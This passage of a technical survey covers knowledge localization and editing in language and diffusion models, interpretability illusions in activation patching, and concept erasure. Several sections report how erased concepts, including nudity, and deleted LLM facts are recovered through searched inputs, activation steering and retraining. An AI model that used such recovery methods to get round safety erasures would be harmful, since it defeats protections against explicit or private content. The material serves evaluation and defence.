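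Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They admit this is surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it should matter where information enters. They also suggest that the question of where information is, which tracing addresses, is different from the question of where to intervene, which editing addresses.

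Tracing did help identify which token to edit. On average, ROME works better at the last token of the subject, where tracing finds large effects, than at other tokens. The study covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

Some layers may also be better places to edit because of how a transformer carries changes forward. Oskin added directions to the residual stream at different depths and measured how well each was preserved at the end. The cosine between the added direction and the final change was 0.11 for directions added before layer 2, and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction, for those added before layer 11. Random directions were preserved best, although they had no function in the model. The best layer for an edit may therefore be the one whose output reaches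 its target with the least distortion, regardless of what that layer stored.

The score that Yang and colleagues use to choose a layer when repairing classifiers also measures how editable a layer is. Each layer's contributions to the difference between the clean and corrupted predictions add up to the same total, because the whole difference has to pass through every layer. That total can't be used to choose between layers, so the score also has to depend on the direction in which an edit would act.

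### Dormant pathways

An edit can also work by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network that copies its input. It turns the number $x$ into three hidden values and combines them:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. It would change if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only $h_3$ passes the input on to the output.

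Suppose the network receives 1, and an experimenter wants it to behave as if it had received 5. Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from one run to another. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, the experimenter replaces the component along $v$:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+v\,v^{\top}(h_{\text{source}}-h)$$

Patching along $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which has no $h_3$ component, gives $(3,2,1)$ and also an output of $2\times2+1=5$. This patch picks up the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, and adds half of it to $h_2$, which has a weight of 2 in the output. Judged by the output alone, the direction seems to store the input.

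This could easily happen in a transformer's MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 directions in its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a case in sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model has to keep track of which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer, to train one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream.

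| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the layer ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

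The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps its effect in both tests. The researchers conclude that the model uses the residual direction and that the MLP direction is an illusion. They found a similar direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

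### The link to rank-one edits

A rank-one edit can use the same trick. It makes the matrix respond to an input direction, and this direction may lie partly among those that the old matrix ignored. Makelov and colleagues took ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and looked for the most similar intervention of the form

$$x\;\rightarrow\;x-(v^{\top}x)\,v$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP's second matrix and $v$ can have any length. This has the same effect on the layer's output as changing $W$ to $W-Wvv^{\top}$, another rank-one edit. At layers 20 to 35, the two interventions closely agreed in how well they changed the fact and how much else they altered. When the researchers removed the part of $v$ that $W$ ignores, success fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success.

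The successful interventions therefore depended on a signal that reaches the layer but doesn't affect its original output. For the Space Needle, this could be any feature of the MLP's activations that distinguishes that subject from others. This could explain what Hase and colleagues observed, since an edit could use such a signal in many layers, including ones that don't help recall the fact.

Makelov and colleagues consider it an illusion to infer from a successful ROME edit that the edited layer had stored the fact. They don't fault ROME itself, since an edit is supposed to change how the model works.

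### Are the pathways illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They regard these directions as an ordinary result of how a network spreads information over many units. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the copying network, they apply it to $h_3$ by removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output. Patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues call genuine.

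That calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes, but the illusory direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's output. Neither version of the test identifies the illusion in this network. The example is unusually hard because the output responds to only one direction, while GPT-2's MLP output has 768 dimensions.

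The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component rarely flips an answer alone, and that shifting nearly half of the preference is a lot for one direction. In their experiment on facts, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so Wu and colleagues object that it may only return the answer it was trained to return. The experiment on names, however, used new names and sentences for testing.

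Makelov and colleagues also concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions that normally cancel. The copying network has such a pair. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the output by 4, and patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes it by −4. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation an unlikely explanation in general, because it would have to occur in many MLPs and because they also found an effective direction with random weights.

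Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid the question of what counts as an illusion by comparing the effect of patching each trained direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state involves no training, so it measures what the network itself produces there. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

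Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find parts of a model where an edit changes the output more than a real change of input does. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess effect disappeared. With the usual objective, they also found effects at places inside models where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

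By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream. The MLP direction does much worse, because the whole MLP has no helpful effect. The proof covers patching rather than weight edits, but ROME's search for a value also rewards a larger effect on the answer, so the same caution seems reasonable for its edits.

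### Random attention heads

Wang and Veitch show that a weak intervention can easily make a site look special. They started from an earlier study in which researchers steered Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, towards truthful answers. The researchers trained a classifier on each head's activations and chose the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding difference-of-means vectors at those heads made the model more truthful. In Wang and Veitch's replication, the same treatment at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

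They then replaced those vectors with the best edit they could find, a rank-one change whose strength depends on the input, trained to act only through the chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training the same kind of change with no restriction on heads. It often worked just as well at the 16 random heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, edits at 5 of them matched the unrestricted change, and none of those 5 heads had stood out in the classifier test.

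The first comparison favoured the selected heads partly because the classifiers and the steering vectors came from the same activations. A head whose activations poorly separate true answers from false ones also produces a noisy steering vector. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be somewhat connected to what the model treats as true. But intervening elsewhere also made its answers more truthful.

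### Evidence for particular sites

Different parts of a network can still do different jobs. In StyleGAN2, for example, changes to early layers affect shape and changes to late layers affect colour. In diffusion models, earlier studies by Basu and others traced individual concepts, such as artistic style, to a small subset of a U-Net's layers. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for similar patterns in models that use transformer blocks instead of a U-Net.

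They measure how strongly each block uses the words for a concept. For a word $j$ and an image location $i$, the score is the size of what attention adds from that word to that location:

$$\text{cont}_{ij}=\Big\lVert\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,W_O^h v^h_j\Big\rVert$$

Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the word's value vector and $W_O^h$ is the head's output matrix. They average the score over locations, prompts and random starting points, then select the blocks with the highest scores. To check the selection, they give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks still receive "the Batman walking through a desert".

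In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, withholding an artist's name from 4 blocks removed the style for about 80 per cent of artists, even though the other 24 blocks still received the name. This is evidence that the model needs those 4 blocks to produce the style, which a successful edit alone doesn't show. Some concepts were spread across more blocks. Removing Picasso's style typically took 6 to 8 blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. In FLUX, another image model, animals were spread across more blocks than copyrighted characters.

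Zarei and colleagues also compared their 6 selected blocks with every run of 6 consecutive blocks. The selected blocks were effective, lowering the style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.778, but the best run lowered it slightly more, to 0.767. The test also concerns where the prompt's words influence the image, so knowledge of what Batman looks like could be in the text encoder, or in later blocks that build on the selected blocks' output.

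Fine-tuning only the 5 selected blocks removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning all 28 and did less damage to other concepts. Fine-tuning any 5 blocks might do less damage than fine-tuning all 28, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of picking the right ones.

In language models, some edits start from a site chosen by examining the weights. Oskin selected MLP units whose output weights point clearly to one word. One unit in layer 10 pointed to "around". When Oskin pushed the residual stream at layer 8 in the direction that unit's input weights respond to, "around" rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the unit disabled, the same push raised the word only from rank 981 to rank 869. Over twelve units, an average of 86 per cent of the effect passed through the selected unit, while a random push changed neither the unit's activation nor the word's rank.

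Predictions made from the weights were correct about both what would activate the unit and what it would write. This is better evidence than a successful edit at an arbitrary site, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on that unit whenever it writes "around".

Oskin also tested which components matter for individual predictions, where a component is one MLP unit or one channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, removing 13 selected components changed the answer, but removing 13 random ones didn't. Keeping 8 selected components and zeroing all the others at that position preserved the answer. Keeping 8 random components instead didn't preserve the answer in any of 115 predictions.

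How concentrated a concept is may depend on training. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found that models built from units that are easier to interpret represent concepts redundantly. Adding a penalty for units that activate together gathered one concept, previously spread over 562 units, into a single unit without making the model worse overall. The same concept could therefore be stored in one unit in one model and in hundreds in another that performs equally well.

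### Controls for a storage claim

Each meaning of "stored here" calls for its own test and comparison.

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The site carries the information | Predict the concept from its activations | The same prediction from other sites |
| Changing it is enough | Edit it | The unedited model |
| The model needs it | Disable it | Disabling random sites of equal size |
| No other site would do | Edit it | The best edit of equal size at other layers and at random positions |

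Studies omit the last comparison most often, and it is easy to get wrong. The editor should search equally hard for a good edit at every site, because random heads looked useless until Wang and Veitch improved the edit. The edits should also be equally large, since position mattered much less in Syed's largest edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B than in a smaller one. The size of the change in the layer's output is a better basis for comparison than the number of weights changed, because even a rank-one update can overwhelm the rest of the matrix.

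Researchers should report results for each concept separately, because averages made it look as if facts in general are stored in the middle layers, while results for individual facts varied widely.

Even if edits work clearly better at one layer than at the others, that layer may only be easier to edit. One way to check would be to write random associations, which the model never learned, into each layer. If these edits also work best at layer 6, its success with the Space Needle is no evidence that the fact is stored there. If layer 6 has an advantage only for the Space Needle, storage becomes a more plausible explanation.

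Disabling a site, by contrast, can fail to show that it stores a concept, because the model may still produce the concept from a second copy, as in the example with layers 5 and 9. Even if the model stops producing the concept, some of it may remain elsewhere, since people have recovered concepts from models after erasure.

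## Removing a concept and blocking access to it

If someone erases horses from a text-to-image model, the prompt "a horse in a field" might produce an empty field. The model may have lost the ability to draw horses, which is removal. Or it may still be able to draw them, but no longer does so when the prompt contains the word "horse", which is blocked access. The difference matters most when a company publishes the weights, because people who download them can try other inputs, change the activations or train the model further.

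For example, suppose an early matrix turns text vectors of three numbers into vectors of two, and later layers draw a horse whenever they receive $(1,0)$. An edit sets the matrix's first column to zero:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the vector for "horse" is $(1,0,0)$, the output for that word changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$, and the horse disappears. But the vector $(0,0,1)$ still gives $(1,0)$, and the later layers still turn that into a horse. A tester who only types "horse" would conclude that the erasure worked.

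The replacement picture also doesn't show whether the model can't draw horses or merely doesn't respond to the word. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so a coherent picture without a horse is expected in both cases.

### Training a model away from a concept

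Unified Concept Editing computes an erasure directly. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, uses fine-tuning instead. It aims to make images of a concept $c$ less probable:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule, together with the link between a diffusion model's noise predictions and the gradient of its log probability, turns this aim into a training target:

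$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right]$$

The bracket is how much the prompt changes the frozen model's noise prediction. Image generation normally adds a multiple of this difference to make the picture fit the prompt better, while ESD trains the model to subtract it. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the target for $\eta=1$ is −0.1.

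Training needs no photographs. The model being edited generates a partly denoised image from the prompt, and a frozen copy of the original makes the two predictions. Training then moves the edited model towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one image each time.

ESD is meant to make images of horses, for example, less probable whatever the prompt, but training only specifies what the model should predict when the prompt names horses. How far the effect spreads depends on which weights change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the model, and it removed Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt named him. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it also removed aspects of his style from images in the style of other artists. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear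 even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" described its removal of concepts as permanent and said that users could not get around it even with access to the weights. Later tests contradict this for many concepts.

### Switching a concept off while the model runs

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) suppress concepts without changing the generative model's weights. They train a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of one cross-attention block into features. They score each feature for a concept by taking its share of the total activation on images with the concept and subtracting its share on images without it. While the model runs, they multiply the highest-scoring features by a negative number wherever those features are unusually active.

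They compared this with published results for weight edits on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. The table shows how often a classifier no longer found the erased concept, and how often it still recognized other concepts of the same type.

| | Erased style absent | Other styles kept | Erased object absent | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
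| Unified Concept Editing | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 84.2% | 90.1% |

SAeUron suppressed the target style nearly as often as the weight edits did, and it damaged other styles much less. But deleting its extra code brings the style back, so a method can score 97 per cent on ordinary prompts without removing the style from the model.

Suppressing a feature can also spoil the picture. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features locate objects well, but that multiplying them by large negative numbers pushes activations outside their normal range and causes visible flaws. The researchers therefore used the features only to find the patches containing the object, then overwrote those patches with activations from elsewhere in the same image. This gave cleaner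 pictures and averaged 95.3 per cent on UnlearnCanvas, 3.8 points above the best earlier method of this kind for objects.

### Testing for what remains

Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven methods. Besides Unified Concept Editing and the two versions of ESD, they tested:

- RECE, which repeats a computed edit against inputs that still produce the concept
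- a task vector for the concept, subtracted from the weights
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and then trains against them
- gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make images of the concept less probable

They then tried to bring each concept back without changing the erased model's weights. In one test, they searched for an input that still produced the concept. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. In a third, they added extra noise at each step so that the process could move further from its usual path. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept and, in the last column, the percentage in which it recognized unrelated concepts.

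| | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Started image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
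| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but with an input found by search, recognition of the concept ranges from 0.6 to 71.2 per cent. No single test is enough. STEREO did very well with extra noise, but when it was given images that had already been started, it produced the concept in a fifth of them. The task vector did well against the searched input, but when Lu and colleagues hid part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled the gap with a recognizable continuation.

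Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. They place ESD and Unified Concept Editing in the first group and gradient ascent in the second, while the task vector and STEREO don't clearly belong to either. As further evidence, they examined what the models generated in place of the erased concepts. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to produce one replacement for each concept, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied images.

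The three methods that best resisted the search also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent may have removed the concept, or it may have made the model worse at drawing many things. Testing how well that model completes partial images of *other* concepts would help show which explanation is right.

### What a recovery proves

When a test gets an edited model to produce a removed concept, the concept may have come from the test rather than the model. For example, if the original model starts an image and the edited model finishes it, the partial image already contains some of the concept. In the extreme case, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that even an untrained network with random weights can be made to reproduce a chosen picture. Recovering a concept is good evidence that the edited model still knows it only if the same test fails on a model that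 never learned it.

The problem also affects *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used activation steering as a test. The researchers computed a direction for each concept from the original model's activations and added it to the erased model's activations. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with a random direction. They tried two ways of choosing where to steer, and at least one recovered the concept in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. Recovery worked in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

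Shi and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had looked at the test images while designing the method. For cats erased with Unified Concept Editing, the success rate in the exploratory test was 76 per cent. In a new test with the settings fixed beforehand, the detector found cats in only 7 of 48 images, compared with none for a random direction. The direction could also produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it, so some of the recovered content may have come from the direction itself. A failed recovery doesn't prove removal either, since a difference-of-means direction brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where the main method had mostly failed.

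Zhu avoids supplying a direction from the original model. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how strongly one has to push the denoising process before two image detectors agree that the concept has appeared. In theory, the cost of the smallest sufficient push is

$$\mathcal B(E)=-\log P(E)$$

where $P(E)$ is the probability that the model produces the concept without a push. To check the estimates, Zhu generated 1,500 images from each erased model with ordinary prompts and counted how often other detectors found the concept. For nudity, the results were:

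| | Estimated barrier | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (steering at run time) | near 0 | 85.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

The unedited model produced nudity in 88.2 per cent of images, so steering made almost no difference with these explicit prompts. With less explicit prompts from a standard benchmark, the steered model's rate was 14.1 per cent, while RECE's stayed at 1.4 per cent. In all 18 comparisons between two erasures of the same concept, the model whose erasure had the higher barrier produced the concept less often.

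Zhu acknowledges that the barrier is useful only for ranking methods. After Unified Concept Editing erased churches, a detector still found them in 85.9 per cent of the model's images, although the estimated barrier of about 76, taken literally, means the model should essentially never draw one. Other inputs can also bring back a concept despite a high barrier. RECE had some of the highest barriers, but in Lu and colleagues' tests, inputs found by search brought its erased concepts back 58.2 per cent of the time.

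Video models also retain some ability to produce objects that have been erased from them. In *PROBE* (2026), a classifier recognized the objects in 56.2 per cent of the original model's videos. After erasure and an attempt to recover the objects, it recognized them in 35.0 per cent of videos when the erasure was only a negative prompt, and in 10.3 per cent with T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the model.

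### Facts that stay in the middle layers

A language model can stop giving an answer that its activations still contain. If an edit at a late layer replaces "Seattle" with "Paris", someone who reads the residual stream before that layer may still recover "Seattle".

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) tested whether facts could be recovered after model editing had supposedly deleted them, and in some experiments recovered them as much as 89 per cent of the time. A recovery counted as successful if any of a small number of guesses was right, so the figure doesn't mean that the first guess was usually correct. For a password or a telephone number, though, a short list containing the answer may be enough to do harm.

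If the information appears before the output layers, an edit may last longer when it targets the layers where the model looks the fact up. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer. They took the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest to be where the model looks up the sport, and fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. They compared this with fine-tuning components that causal tracing had selected for their effect on the output, random components of the same total size, or the whole model.

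Two tests checked the edits in ways that the usual prompt doesn't cover. One put the question in multiple-choice form. The other retrained the edited model on the original answers for half of the edited facts, then checked whether the other half came back too. If it did, the edit had probably hidden the facts together, and retraining had undone that.

Edits to the lookup layers held up better in both tests, and the activations reflected the new answers more closely. Edits guided by the output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. These results fit with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. They also show that location can affect how long an edit lasts, even when it has little effect on whether the edit works at first. Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers partly by hand, so the approach would be harder to use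 for facts that nobody has studied.

### Other paths and other copies

If a concept comes back after an edit, the edited site was on one path to the concept, and the model has at least one other. Of the four meanings of "stored here", the edit shows only that changing the site was enough to change the usual output. This is particularly clear for ESD-x and Unified Concept Editing, which leave every weight outside cross-attention unchanged, so whatever those weights contribute to drawing a cat is still in the model.

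Two paths can lead to the same copy of a concept. In the example with the horse, two text vectors reach the same later layers, and damaging those layers would stop both. If two layers each supply "Seattle", however, there are two copies, and an editor has to change both. Recovering a concept through another prompt doesn't show whether the model has one copy or two.

### The case for removal

A reasonable standard for removal is that the concept should be about as hard to recover as in a model that never learned it. Requiring that nothing can ever bring the concept back is too strict, since even a random network fails that standard. Even leaving a concept out of the training data is difficult in practice. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to exclude explicit images, still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version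 1.4.

Gradient ascent comes close to meeting the requirement in Lu and colleagues' tests. It started from the same partly finished images as the other methods, and the concept appeared in only 3.2 per cent of the results, so the supplied image wasn't enough on its own to produce the concept. But gradient ascent also damaged unrelated concepts, which is the main reason to doubt that it meets the requirement.

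Zhu's repair of an existing edit did less obvious damage. Zhu identified the ways in which a model edited with Unified Concept Editing still produced nudity, then applied further edits against them. These edits reduced the rate of nudity from 16.2 per cent to zero in 1,500 images and raised the estimated barrier from about 0 to 245. But the same number of edits in random directions also reduced the rate to 1.4 per cent, and the images came from ordinary prompts, so the results are stronger evidence of suppression than of removal.

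The best evidence comes from language models trained to store particular facts in known weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as telephone numbers and email addresses. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights in most of the network. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The researchers therefore knew which weights stored each person's details without relying on causal tracing or a successful edit.

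They then applied current unlearning methods to three of the groups. The methods did well judged by the models' answers, but they changed the wrong weights, and the details resurfaced under further tests. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the details more thoroughly than the current methods did and made them hard to recover.

This suggests that erasure often fails because the editor has missed some of the relevant weights, and that a network can lose a fact without losing much else. But the experiment made erasure easier than usual by storing the facts to erase and the facts to keep in separate weights. In an ordinary model, the two sets of facts may share weights, and nobody knows which weights store them.
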